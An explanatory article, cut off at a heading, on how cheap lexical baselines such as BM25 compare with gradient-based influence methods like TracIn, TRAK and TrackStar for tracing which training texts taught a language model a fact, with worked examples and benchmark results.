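# When cheap lexical baselines match expensive methods for explaining model behavior

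## What is being explained, and the cheap and expensive ways to do it

A large language model stores what it learns from text in billions of numerical parameters that nobody can read directly, so researchers have built tools to explain its behavior. Many of these tools need a lot of computation, and in several careful comparisons much simpler methods have matched or beaten them. An early example, *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2022), looked for the training sentences that had taught a model a given fact. BM25, a 1994 search formula that only matches words and uses nothing from the model, scored 77.55 out of 100. TracIn, which uses the model's gradients (the directions in which training would push its parameters), scored 62.38.

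Explaining a model's behavior can mean at least three things. Suppose a model completes "Marie Curie was born in" with "Warsaw". A researcher may want to know which training documents are responsible for that answer. Researchers call this training data attribution, or fact tracing when the aim is to find the documents from which the model learned a particular fact. A researcher may instead want to know what happens inside the model as it answers, and in particular what a given activation represents. An activation is the vector of numbers that a layer of the model computes at a given token, which is a word or part of a word. A safety team may instead want to know whether the model has some aim or habit that doesn't show in ordinary use.

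The question about training data can be about supporting documents, which state or imply the fact, or about influential documents, which change the model's output when someone trains on them or removes them, regardless of their content. A biography of Curie is a supporting document, but removing it may change nothing if the training data contain twenty others. A list of Polish scientists might push the model toward "Warsaw" without giving anyone's birthplace. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) therefore scores methods separately on finding each kind of document.

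Two measures are often used to score a ranked list. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) takes one divided by the rank of the first correct document and averages this over all queries. If the first correct document is ranked first for one query, second for another and tenth for a third, the MRR is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1) / 3, or about 0.53. The 77.55 above is an MRR multiplied by 100. Recall@k is the share of a query's correct documents that appear in the top k. Chang and colleagues instead use the name for the share of facts with at least one supporting passage in the top ten, and the two definitions can give very different results. For a fact with 50 supporting documents, a perfect ranking has a recall@10 of 20% under the usual definition but counts as a full success under theirs.

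### Matching words

Stephen Robertson and colleagues at City University in London developed BM25 for document search. It is a lexical method: it scores a text only by the words it shares with the query, and word order plays no part. Many variants exist, and the choice seems to matter little. Kamphuis, de Vries and colleagues (2020), in *Which BM25 Do You Mean?*, ran eight of them on three newswire collections and found no significant differences in how well they searched. This is the version in the open-source search library Lucene, with exact document lengths:

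score(query, document) = Σ IDF(t) × tf / ( tf + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L / Lavg) )

IDF(t) = ln( 1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5) )

The sum runs over the words t of the query. Here tf is the number of times t occurs in the document, L is the document's length in words, Lavg is the average length in the collection, N is the number of documents, and n is the number that contain t. IDF, or inverse document frequency, gives rare words more weight. The fraction next to it grows with each repetition of a word but never reaches 1, so repeating "Warsaw" a hundred times can raise a document's score only by a limited amount. The constant k₁ sets how fast the fraction levels off, and b sets the penalty for long documents. Kamphuis and colleagues used k₁ = 0.9 and b = 0.4.

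Now take the query "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" and a collection of just three sentences.

| Sentence | Length | Words shared with the query | BM25 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867 | 7 | Curie, was, born, in, Warsaw | 2.49 |
| B. Warsaw lies on the Vistula | 5 | Warsaw | 0.26 |
| C. The chemist who discovered polonium came from the Polish capital | 10 | none | 0 |

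The average length is 22/3, or 7.33 words. For sentence A the length term is 0.9 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 7/7.33), which comes to 0.88. A word that occurs in one sentence of the three has an IDF of ln(1 + 2.5/1.5) = 0.98, so "Curie", "was" and "born" each add 0.98 × 1/1.88 = 0.52. The word "in" occurs twice and adds 0.98 × 2/2.88 = 0.68, which is less than double. "Warsaw" occurs in two of the three sentences, has an IDF of only 0.47, and adds 0.25. (In Robertson's original formula the IDF lacks the "1 +", and a word found in more than half the documents gets a negative weight. "Warsaw" would then count against sentence B and push it below C.)

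With a little arithmetic and no model, BM25 scores the sentence that states the fact far above the one that only mentions the city. But it gives sentence C a zero, the same score an unrelated sentence would get, even though C also supports the fact for any reader who knows who discovered polonium.

Shared words can also mislead. The sentence "Marie Curie was in Paris when her niece was born in Warsaw" contains every word of the query but gives no evidence about where Marie herself was born. If we add it to the collection as a fourth sentence and update the statistics, it scores 2.35 and sentence A drops to 1.82, so the wrong sentence now ranks first. A document that is worded like the query but contains no relevant evidence is a lexical distractor.

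"In" counts for more than "Warsaw" in this example only because there are just three sentences. In a collection of a million sentences, where "in" might occur in 400,000 and "Warsaw" in 100, the IDF weights would be about 0.9 and 9.2, and the names would almost entirely determine the result.

### Comparing vectors

Other cheap methods try to get past exact wording by turning each text into a vector. They then rank documents by the cosine of the angle between the document's vector u and the query's vector v:

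cos(u, v) = u · v / ( |u| |v| )

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. An embedding baseline gets its vectors from a separate text-embedding model, which is trained to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. Chang and colleagues used one called Gecko. Such a model has a fair chance of placing sentence C near the query, because text about polonium tends to be about Curie too, and "the Polish capital" means "Warsaw".

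Representation similarity (RepSim) uses the same cosine similarity but takes the vectors from the model under study. The researcher feeds in a document, reads the activations at some layer and averages them over the tokens. Akyürek and colleagues used this method under the name EMBED. A RepSim ranking depends on what the model under study has learned, unlike the ranking from an embedding baseline, which is the same for every model.

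Similarity between a model's representations of two examples doesn't establish that training on one affected its output on the other. In *TRAK*, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) tested whether several attribution methods capture this effect. They trained many copies of a model on random subsets of its training data. For each subset, they summed the scores a method gave its examples, then checked whether these sums ranked the copies' actual outputs correctly. On an image classifier and a small language model, representation similarity (RepSim) could not meaningfully predict the outputs. RepSim therefore fails at least one fair test, though a benchmark that only tested retrieval of supporting documents would not have shown this.

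### Estimating the effect of removing a document

An influence function estimates how the model's output would change if one training document were missing. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought the technique from statistics into deep learning. The derivation takes only a few steps, which *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) sets out in roughly the following order.

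L(z, θ) is the loss on a document z, which measures how badly a model with parameters θ predicts z. Training looks for the parameters θ₀ that minimize the average loss over all n training documents. The direct way to measure the influence of z on a query q (a prompt together with its answer) is to delete z, retrain from scratch and see how much the loss on q rises. A large rise means the model was relying on z. But this takes one complete training run per document, which is impractical for a language model.

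So replace the deletion with a dial. Give z a small extra weight ε and minimize

(1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ)

At ε = 0 this is ordinary training. At ε = −1/n the extra term cancels the share of z in the average, which amounts to deleting it. Call the best parameters at each setting θ(ε). At a minimum the slope is zero:

(1/n) Σ ∇L(zᵢ, θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

Here ∇L is the gradient, the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each parameter. This equation holds for every small ε, so differentiate it with respect to ε and then set ε to zero. That gives

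H dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ₀) = 0, and therefore dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ₀)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. It records how the slope for each parameter changes as every other parameter moves. What remains is to carry the shift in the parameters over to the query, by the chain rule, and to turn the dial to −1/n:

rise in loss on q when z goes ≈ (1/n) ∇L(q, θ₀)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ₀)

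The score is the query's gradient times the inverse Hessian times the training document's gradient. A large positive value means that z helped the model predict q.

A one-parameter model shows how accurate the approximation is. If the data are 1, 2 and 6, and the loss is half the squared distance between θ and each number, training yields the mean, 3. Without the 6 it would yield 1.5, a drop of 1.5. The gradient at 6 is 3 − 6 = −3 and H is 1, so dθ/dε is 3, and multiplying by −1/3 predicts a drop of 1. The formula correctly predicts a drop but underestimates it by a third. With a thousand data points, the error would be a tenth of a percent.

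The inverse Hessian carries information about all the other training examples. A document's pull on the parameters moves the model far only in directions that those examples constrain loosely. Koh and Liang showed why this matters using a logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) that told handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the Hessian, every training image of a 7 was rated helpful for recognizing a test image of a 7, though many were harmful. A plain inner product of the pixels, which takes very little compute, did not capture the influences accurately either. On this simple model, then, the extra computation was worthwhile. In a companion test with all ten digits, the full method's estimates also closely matched the measured effects of removing images and retraining.

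### Why the Hessian costs so much, and four ways around it

A model with p parameters has a Hessian with p² entries, and Koh and Liang calculate that forming and inverting it takes on the order of np² + p³ operations, where n is the number of training examples. For a model with one billion parameters, that means 10¹⁸ entries and 10²⁷ operations. Koh and Liang avoid forming the Hessian explicitly by approximating the answer iteratively. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) point out in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* that this often takes thousands of iterations, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient. Scoring the candidate documents also requires a gradient for every document, each as large as the model.

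The other difficulty, which more hardware would not remove, is that the derivation assumes training has reached a single lowest point. Large networks have many equally good solutions, and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them, so the Hessian may have no usable inverse. Grosse and colleagues adopt the usual repair, which replaces the Hessian with the better-behaved Gauss-Newton matrix and adds a small constant to the diagonal. The formula then estimates a slightly different quantity, which is how the trained model would respond to some extra weight on z if a penalty held it close to its present outputs and parameters. They checked their estimates against that quantity and left open how well it stands in for the original one. An influence score that estimates the new quantity accurately may therefore still be a poor guide to what a user wanted to know.

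Four approximations recur in the comparisons with cheap baselines:

- TracIn drops the Hessian and adds up the plain dot products of the two gradients at several saved stages of training. (Texts that share words tend to have similar gradients, so this can come close to word matching.)
- TRAK, the method of Park and colleagues, treats the network as if it were linear near its trained parameters, shrinks every gradient by a random projection, and then applies a known formula for leaving one example out of a logistic regression.
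- EK-FAC treats each layer separately and builds its part of the curvature matrix from two much smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, two matrices with 4,096 rows take the place of one with nearly 17 million. Grosse and colleagues used it on models of up to 52 billion parameters.
- TrackStar, from Chang and colleagues, rescales each gradient by its typical size during training, projects it down to 65,536 numbers, corrects it with a curvature estimate from both training and query examples, and sets its length to one. One stored vector per document then serves every later query.

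These shortcuts introduce error, and for TRAK there is now a theory of how much. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) analyzes each step separately, mainly for models with fewer parameters than training examples. The leave-one-out formula adds little error. The linear approximation and the random projection can each add a lot, and the paper's bound on the error from the linear approximation is of the same order as the influence itself. As a result, TRAK does not preserve the exact ranking of training examples, though it still separates the very influential ones from the rest. That is good enough for picking a shortlist, but less reassuring when the score is an MRR, which depends on the exact rank of the first correct document.

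Even with such shortcuts, the expensive methods take a lot of compute. In *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues, 2026), scoring 100,000 documents for one prompt with EK-FAC took about an hour on 16 GPUs, on a model with about a billion parameters. Kamphuis and colleagues measured between 52 and 123 milliseconds for a BM25 query in Lucene on a desktop computer. The collections and hardware differ, but the ratio in processor time is roughly in the hundreds of thousands. TracIn-style methods need less compute than EK-FAC but more than BM25. Sindlinger and colleagues note that gradient similarity without any curvature correction needs no preparatory pass over the training data, while TrackStar needs one and EK-FAC needs two.

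### Reading activations and looking for hidden behavior

When the question is what an activation represents, the expensive tool is usually a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a network that rewrites an activation x as a long list of features f, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from the list. In its simplest form:

f = ReLU(W x + b), and x ≈ D f + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the SAE learns W, D, b and c. Its training penalizes both poor reconstruction and too much activity in the list. Nobody specifies the features in advance. Researchers hope that each feature will have one meaning, so that one is active on text about Poland, for example, and another on text about chemistry. A person or another language model then has to read the texts on which a feature is active and write down what it seems to mean.

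A linear probe starts instead from a property the researcher picks, such as whether a statement is true. The researcher collects activations x for labelled examples and fits a weight vector w and a constant b so that w · x + b is positive when the property holds and negative when it does not. This is ordinary logistic regression and takes very little computing. But a probe can only detect a property that somebody has already thought of and labelled, and finding the property in the activations does not prove that the model uses it.

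An alignment audit investigates whether a model has hidden or unintended aims or behaviors. Researchers test audit tools on model organisms, which are models they deliberately train to have a known flaw, so that they can check an audit's findings against the right answer. Auditors with black-box tools have only the model's inputs and outputs, so they converse with it, vary the prompts and compare the replies. White-box tools, such as SAEs and probes, use the model's weights or activations. The low-effort baseline in an audit is often a well-chosen set of questions put to the model.

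### Three senses of "cheap"

A method can be cheap because it needs no access to the model, because it needs no gradients, or because it doesn't require training a tool first. As the table shows, a method can be cheap in one of these ways but not in another.

| Method | What it needs from the model under study | Gradients of that model | Tool to train first |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | nothing | no | none |
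| Embedding baseline | nothing | no | none, given an existing embedding model |
| Prompting | inputs and outputs | no | none |
| RepSim | activations | no | none |
| Linear probe | activations | no | a small classifier, from labelled examples |
| Sparse autoencoder | activations | no | a large network |
| TracIn | weights, at several stages of training | yes | none |
| TRAK, EK-FAC, TrackStar | weights | yes | none, but a curvature estimate to fit |

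In fact tracing, the methods differ mostly in whether they need access to the model and its gradients. BM25 needs neither, so for a given query it returns the same ranking whether or not the model has learned Curie's birthplace. RepSim's rankings can differ between those two models, but it requires running every document through the model once. Gradients hardly matter in the comparison between sparse autoencoders and probes, since both use the same activations. The extra work is in training the SAE and interpreting its features. In an audit, permission may limit the choice of method more than compute does. An outside auditor who can only send prompts cannot run a probe with any amount of compute, while the model's developer can run everything in the table.

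## Tracing facts in a fine-tuned model: the 2022 FTRACE benchmark

Until 2022, researchers had mostly used training data attribution on classifiers, often to find bad examples in the training set. Nobody had measured how well it could find the text from which a language model learned a fact, partly because the original training data may state a fact in hundreds of places, with no record of which ones mattered. Akyürek and colleagues at Google Research and MIT proposed a way around this problem, which they called novel fact injection.

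The researchers choose facts that the model doesn't know and fine-tune it (train it a little further) on sentences that state those facts. If the model then gets the facts right, it should have learned them from those sentences. The researchers know which sentences state which fact, so they can check the output of any attribution method.

### From Wikipedia sentences to an answer key

The main dataset, FTRACE-TREx, takes its sentences from TREx, a collection of Wikipedia abstracts annotated with the facts in each sentence. Each of the 1,560,453 training examples is a sentence with the subject or object of a fact blanked out, and the model has to fill it in. The 31,479 test queries are template sentences with a blank, such as "Mishal Husain works for ___", where the answer is the BBC. Every training sentence annotated with the same fact as a query counts as a supporting document for that query.

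The model was mT5-base, which has 580 million parameters. Its original training data included all of Wikipedia, so many of these facts were not new to it. The right answer was among its top three guesses for 24.3% of the queries before fine-tuning and 47.42% afterwards. To isolate novel facts, the researchers kept only the queries for which all three guesses were wrong before fine-tuning and the first guess was right afterwards.

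This filter doesn't make the answer key fully reliable. The right answer may already have been the model's fourth guess before fine-tuning, so that training only had to raise its rank slightly. The model may also infer a fact from a sentence that states a different one, such as Barack Obama's birth in Hawaii from a sentence about his birth in Honolulu. The annotations mostly leave out such indirect evidence, so a method that retrieved the Honolulu sentence would get no credit for it.

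### A shortlist that favors the neural methods

TracIn, the gradient method in the comparison, took about 15 minutes of GPU time per query to score a few hundred sentences. At that rate, scoring all 1.56 million would have taken a month or more for each query. (TrackStar made gradient searches of a whole pretraining corpus practical two years later.) So the researchers had each method rank a shortlist, which they put together separately for every query:

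- all the supporting sentences
- the 100 sentences that BM25 ranked highest
- 100 random sentences with the same answer as the query
- 100 other random sentences

The neural methods' MRRs are upper bounds because these methods ranked only a shortlist of sentences. If TracIn ranks the first supporting sentence third on the shortlist, it scores 1/3 for that query. In the full collection, another 97 sentences might rank above that one, and the score would drop to 1/100. The score could never rise, because adding wrong sentences to a list can't move a right one closer to the top.

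Unlike the other methods, BM25 gains almost nothing from the shortlist. The shortlist includes its top 100 sentences, so every sentence left out has a lower BM25 score. If the first supporting sentence is in the top 100, it has the same rank on the shortlist as in the full collection. If it isn't, the query adds less than 0.01 to the average in both cases. Any method that scores below BM25 on the shortlist would therefore also score below it on the full collection.

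### BM25 wins on real facts

The table gives all scores multiplied by 100. For the neural methods on FTRACE-TREx, it shows the better of two runs, one using checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from fine-tuning and one using checkpoints from the original training. Precision@10 is the share of the top ten results that are correct.

| Method | FTRACE-TREx, MRR | FTRACE-TREx, recall@10 | FTRACE-SYNTH, MRR | FTRACE-SYNTH, precision@10 |
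|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 77.55 | 60.89 | 87.69 | 52.02 |
| TracIn | 62.38 | 57.54 | 100.00 | 99.50 |
| RepSim | 64.29 | 57.89 | 99.58 | 97.12 |
| TracIn + RepSim | 67.66 | 61.72 | 100.00 | 98.07 |
| Any sentence with the same answer | 14.50 | 10.32 | 36.47 | 30.43 |

On real facts, BM25 has the highest MRR by about ten points, meaning it was better at putting a supporting sentence at or near the top, even though the researchers ran it at its default settings and tuned its rivals extensively. On recall@10, which measures how well a method fills the top ten with supporting sentences, BM25 tied with the sum of TracIn and RepSim. BM25 scored 60.89 and the combined method 61.72, a difference well within BM25's margin of error of 2.31. The paper's text describes BM25 as a little better than the best neural result on both measures, but its table shows the combined method slightly ahead on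 recall.

TracIn's score depended heavily on the set-up. With the checkpoints from the original training, its MRR fell by 33 points if the researchers didn't scale every gradient to length one, and by 25 points if they counted the end-of-sentence marker as part of the answer. Park and colleagues later ran a similar test on a smaller version of mT5 and got an MRR of 9 for TracIn, 42 for their own method, TRAK, and 77 for BM25. BM25's score hardly changed between the two tests, as one would expect, because BM25 doesn't use the model.

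The shortlist probably hid a large part of BM25's lead. In *FASTTRACK*, Chen, Kang and colleagues (2024) had the methods search a fixed pool of 10,000 FTRACE-TREx sentences for 100 queries. BM25's first result was correct for 83% of the queries and TracIn's for 19%. On F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, BM25 reached 0.40, TracIn 0.02 and RepSim 0.01. The choice of checkpoints may explain some of TracIn's drop, because they came from fine-tuning, where TracIn had also done worse in the original study.

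These results also all come from mT5, a fairly small model of an older design, and Akyürek and colleagues warned that other models might behave differently. Later evidence from a different model still favors BM25. In *DATE-LM* (2025), a broader benchmark of attribution methods, BM25 had an MRR of 0.68 on a subset of FTRACE with the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, compared with 0.35 for the best of six neural methods.

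### Invented entities reverse the result

The researchers suspected that real facts put the neural methods at a disadvantage, so they built a second dataset, FTRACE-SYNTH, from facts that no model could have learned before fine-tuning. It has 5,000 invented entities, linked at random by 37 relations such as "was born in". Each entity has four names. Entity 4, for example, appears as "4-entity", "entity-4", "IV-entity" and "entity-IV". Each relation has two phrasings, so a query about a birthplace can use different words from its supporting sentence. mT5 answered none of the queries correctly before fine-tuning and 81% afterwards.

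BM25 does worse than TracIn here. Its first result is still usually right, but only about half of its top ten are, compared with nearly all of TracIn's. This is because the version of BM25 tested splits text at spaces, so it treats "entity-4" and "IV-entity" as unrelated words. To answer the queries, the fine-tuned model has had to learn that they name the same thing.

This is good evidence that a method with access to the model can find support that word matching misses. It is much weaker evidence that gradients help, because on this dataset RepSim, which only compares activations, comes within half a point of TracIn on MRR and within three points on precision@10.

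The names are also far stranger than those in ordinary text, where a person or a city usually keeps at least part of its name from one sentence to the next. FTRACE-SYNTH differs from FTRACE-TREx in several ways at once. Its facts are certain to be new, its wording varies, and its random links rule out indirect inference, so comparing the two can't show which change made the difference.

### Saturation

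Akyürek and colleagues suspected two main causes. One was saturation, their term for what happens when the model already gives the right answer with near certainty, so that the loss and its gradient are close to zero. For a single predicted token, the gradient contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to that token. Going from 50% to 99% confidence shrinks this factor from 0.5 to 0.01. (*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, by Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), describes a repair that removes the factor.) mT5 had been trained on all of Wikipedia before fine-tuning, so its gradients may have been small for many facts. The earlier training could also have spread the credit for a fact thinly over many similar sentences.

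One surprising result fits this explanation. TracIn's score of 62.38 on the novel facts came from using checkpoints from early in the model's original training. It scored only 48.56 with checkpoints from fine-tuning, when the model was learning or had learned the answers.

But another result, in the paper's appendix, conflicts with the saturation explanation. The researchers also tested facts that mT5 had learned in pretraining. Saturation should be worst for these facts when TracIn uses the later checkpoints, from fine-tuning, because the model already knew them before fine-tuning started. Yet TracIn scored 64.18 with those checkpoints and 54.45 with the early ones. Perhaps the model answered correctly but without high confidence, which would leave some gradient for TracIn to use. Either way, saturation as the paper describes it doesn't account for both results.

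### Word overlap

BM25 may also have done well because the queries and the Wikipedia sentences mostly use the same names for the same things. Chen and colleagues tested how much this matters by running the queries through an automatic paraphraser. The share of queries for which BM25's first result was correct fell from 83% to 62%, which is still more than three times TracIn's share on the original wording. However, a paraphrase would normally keep the names of people and places, and names contribute most of a BM25 score.

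The annotations may also help BM25. TREx's annotations are semi-automatic, and some sentences count as support merely because they mention both halves of a fact. For the query "Kenneth Leighton plays ___" (piano), one supporting sentence says that the composer wrote a prize-winning piece for piano, but not that he played it. A method that looks for "Kenneth", "Leighton" and "piano" in the same sentence will do well on labels like this one, regardless of what the model learned from the sentence. The paper prints only a few such examples, so it's hard to say how common they are.

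The neural methods also matched words, often less well. For a query about Mishal Husain's employer, all three methods ranked the same supporting sentence first, about a BBC spelling contest she worked on. TracIn's next two choices were about a Pakistani physicist named Tasneem Zehra Husain and a man named Husain from Sarawak in Malaysia, apparently because of the shared surname. In the examples Chen and colleagues examined, TracIn tended to retrieve sentences with the same answer in the blank, whatever the rest of the sentence was about.

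A comparison of the model's layers supports the same conclusion. Akyürek and colleagues ran TracIn and RepSim on many layers and combinations of layers, expecting some to hold more factual information than others. Both methods worked best on the embedding layer, the first one. This layer gives each token a fixed vector before the model processes any context, so "Warsaw" has the same vector in every sentence.

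The researchers concluded that much of RepSim's success comes from lexical similarity. That seems right, and the best version of RepSim could even be called a kind of word matcher, because it averaged the vectors of the embedding layer and so ignored word order, as BM25 does. Its advantage over BM25 was that similar words can have similar vectors. But it gave a common word like "the" as much weight as a rare surname, which may be partly why it performed worse than BM25.

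They were more cautious about TracIn. Its gradient at the embedding layer is zero for any word that doesn't occur in the text, but it also carries information about context because it has passed back through the whole model.

### Removing the supporting sentences

Novel fact injection assumes that the model learned each fact from the sentences that state it. To test this, Park and colleagues picked 50 novel facts, deleted all 10,780 training examples labelled as support for them, and fine-tuned the smaller mT5 again from its original state. If the assumption held, the model should have failed on nearly all 50, but its accuracy fell by only 12%. Deleting BM25's top-ranked examples for each fact lowered accuracy by 10%, and deleting TRAK's lowered it by 34%.

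They suggest that the model can combine facts or pick up a pattern. A sentence saying that a person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian may help it guess that a person from Korea is Korean. On this view TRAK was finding influential documents, which the benchmark didn't count unless they also stated the fact.

Yu and colleagues repeated the test with better controls. They found that a model retrained with nothing removed gets only about 86% of such facts right, because no two training runs are the same. Park and colleagues had measured their drops from 100%, so the 12% drop may have been mostly noise. Yu and colleagues compared each retrained model with a control and deleted 11,522 examples for every method. TRAK did much worse in their test, with a drop of 8 points, but they ran it on a single model, while the original test had averaged over several.

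However, the finding about the labels held up. Deleting every supporting example lowered the model's score by 9 points. BM25's choices included 76% of those examples, and deleting its choices lowered the score by 15 points. EK-FAC, another gradient method, chose only 17% of the supporting examples, but deleting its choices lowered the score by 30 points, or by 44 with the repaired gradients. BM25 was much better at finding sentences that state a fact, but most of the sentences the model depended on were not labeled as supporting examples.

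## Tracing facts through a whole pretraining corpus: TrackStar and BM25

The FTRACE tests covered only fine-tuning, but language models learn most of their facts in pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. Chang and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this harder case by training a model with 8 billion parameters from scratch on English C4, a collection of web text with 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages. Then they looked for the passages behind 5,415 facts, which they put to the model as prompts such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:". Every method had to search all 365 million passages, without a shortlist like the one in the FTRACE tests.

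Some of the facts are obscure, with fewer than ten passages in C4 that mention both halves of the fact, while others have more than 100,000. For their main results, the researchers traced the correct answer, even for the roughly 1,600 prompts that the model got wrong. In a separate analysis, they traced the wrong answers it gave for those prompts.

### How TrackStar scores a passage

TrackStar, the gradient method they built for this, turns every passage and every query into a vector and ranks the passages by cosine similarity:

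score = cos( G(query), G(passage) ), where G(z) = R^(−1/2) P ( ∇L(z) / √V )

Reading the formula for G from the inside out gives five steps:

1. Compute ∇L(z), the gradient of the loss on the text z. For a passage the loss covers every token, and for a query it covers only the answer. TrackStar leaves out the token-embedding layer, which is the layer where TracIn and RepSim had worked best in 2022.
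2. Divide each entry of the gradient by √V, its typical size. Some parameters get large gradients from almost any text and would otherwise dominate the comparison. The optimizer, the algorithm that updates the parameters during training, already keeps these typical sizes, so the correction costs very little.
3. Compress the result with a random projection P. TrackStar groups the layers into 16 blocks and multiplies each block's gradient matrix by a random matrix on either side, which leaves a grid of 64 by 64 numbers. The 16 grids together hold 65,536 numbers. Random projections roughly preserve the dot products between vectors.
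4. Multiply by R^(−1/2), where R is a stand-in for the Hessian that records the directions in which gradients tend to be large. This step shrinks those directions.
5. Scale the vector to length one, so that a passage can't rank highly just because its gradient is long.

Earlier methods estimated R from the training passages alone. TrackStar mixes in an estimate from the queries, R = λ R_query + (1 − λ) R_train, with λ = 0.99 on C4. It does this because all prompts about countries contain the words "is located in the following country:", so their gradients share a large component unrelated to any particular fact.

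A two-number example shows what the mixing does. Let the first number stand for the shared wording and the second for the fact, and let the query be (10, 1). A passage that states the fact in other words is (1, 1), and a passage with the same wording about some other place is (10, 0). The cosines are 0.77 and 0.995, so the wrong passage wins. Now divide the first number by 10 everywhere. The query becomes (1, 1) and the passages (0.1, 1) and (1, 0), the cosines are 0.77 and 0.71, and the right passage wins. (BM25's IDF weights do a similar job when they discount words that occur everywhere.)

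The index of passage vectors for C4 takes up 87 terabytes, probably more than a hundred times the size of the text. The 8-billion-parameter model would have benefited from longer vectors, but the researchers didn't have enough memory for them.

### The tail-patch test

Retraining an 8-billion-parameter model without a passage, to see what changes, was out of the question. Chang and colleagues instead measured what happens when the finished model trains on the passage once more. They called this the tail-patch test, and it works like this:

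1. Give the finished model the prompt and record the probability of the correct answer.
2. Train the model for a single step on one retrieved passage, with the same settings as in pretraining.
3. Record the probability again. The difference is the passage's score.
4. Go back to the original model and repeat for each of the method's top ten passages, then average over passages and queries.

A score of +2% means that the answer's probability rises by two percentage points on average, for example from 30% to 32%.

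C4 has no labels showing which passages support a fact, so the researchers scored the search by having another language model judge each retrieved passage. In a hand check, 13% of the passages the model accepted did not support the fact, and 11% of those it rejected did.

| Method, searching all of C4 | MRR | Facts with support in the top ten | Tail-patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
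| Gecko embeddings | 0.636 | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | +2.11% |
| TrackStar without R | 0.252 | 39.3% | +1.95% |
| TrackStar without R or unit length | 0.003 | 1.5% | +0.04% |

BM25 is about twice as good as TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages raise the answer's probability about two and a half times as much. TrackStar still finds support for half the facts in its top ten results from 365 million passages. That is a large advance for a gradient method, and most of it comes from simply scaling vectors to length one.

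### Even the right sentences had less effect

The researchers ran a second test on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences from TREx, where each fact has about 2.5 labelled supporting sentences. The model had trained on C4, not this collection, so the test shows which sentences would influence the model, not necessarily the ones that taught it the fact. But the labels allow a comparison that C4 doesn't, because the researchers could also run the tail-patch test on the labelled sentences.

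| Method, searching TREx | MRR | Tail-patch, top result only | Tail-patch, top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled supporting sentences | – | +0.89% | +0.52% |
| BM25 | 0.592 | +0.81% | +0.41% |
| Gecko embeddings | 0.620 | +0.94% | +0.31% |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | +1.90% | +0.90% |

So even a perfect search for supporting sentences would score lower than TrackStar on the tail-patch test, which means BM25's low score there can't be due only to its retrieval mistakes. TrackStar still had the highest tail-patch score and the lowest MRR when the prompts were reworded in two different ways.

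The labels again favor word matching. Within a Wikipedia abstract that states a fact, any sentence that names both halves of the fact counts as support. The researchers added this rule because too many real supporting sentences went unlabelled without it, and they acknowledge that it creates a slight bias. That bias can't explain BM25's larger lead on C4, where a language model judged support.

TRAK did far worse here than in earlier tests. With 300 distractors per query, as in Park and colleagues' test, it reached an MRR of 0.401, close to the original result. On all 19.6 million sentences, its MRR was 0.001, and the sentences it chose slightly lowered the probability of the right answer. This happened because TRAK doesn't scale its vectors to length one and because it applies a correction for the model's confidence once per text instead of once per token. In a separate comparison, applying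 the correction per text instead of per token was enough to lower the MRR from 0.122 to 0.001. If a flaw wrongly moves one sentence in 100,000 to the top, it will rarely affect a list of 300, but it will put about 200 wrong sentences ahead of the right one in a list of 19.6 million.

### What the influential passages were

Chang and colleagues found a clear gap between supporting documents and influential ones, at least as the tail-patch test measures influence. They then sorted TrackStar's top ten C4 passages by how they related to the query. For medium-frequency facts, nearly 40% of the passages stated the fact, and another 40% matched at least part of one of the two names. Across all facts, 62% of the passages contained at least part of the answer.

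Many of the passages that didn't state the fact seem to affect what the model would guess if it knew nothing specific. A passage that mentions New York makes "New York" a little more likely as the answer to any question about a city. For the prompt "Disneyland is named after", TrackStar's first choice was a passage about Gerlaw City, which was named after Robert Gerlaw. The passage has nothing to do with Walt Disney, but it shows that places are often named after people.

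Partial name matches were more common for rare facts. The model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, and TrackStar's top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California who writes about Ethiopia. The model may have produced an Ethiopian city because the name is Ethiopian, without having learned anything about Shumye. If so, this passage explains the answer better than a death notice would, and an auditor who saw only BM25's results could wrongly conclude that the model had learned the fact.

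Other passages support the fact indirectly. For the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema, the top passage said he was born in Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a good guess.

Some of the passages TrackStar ranked highly were just noise. The top passage for "Cadillac was formed in the city of" advertised a podcast about comics and 1990s nostalgia. The researchers noticed that such errors were often long or repetitive passages, where many weak similarities may add up to a high score. They sorted passages into kinds mostly by matching names, so the sorting describes what TrackStar ranked highly but doesn't prove that each kind of passage influenced the model.

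The gap narrowed as models improved. When the researchers repeated the TREx search with models of 154 million and 1 billion parameters and with earlier stages of training, TrackStar's MRR rose with model size and amount of training. They concluded that more capable models rely more on text that states a fact. That's plausible, but a better model might also produce cleaner gradients, which would improve TrackStar's search even if the model relied on the same passages. The trend covers only three models, all trained on the same corpus, and even for the largest, the labelled sentences had much less effect than the passages TrackStar chose.

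### Does a one-step test favor gradient methods?

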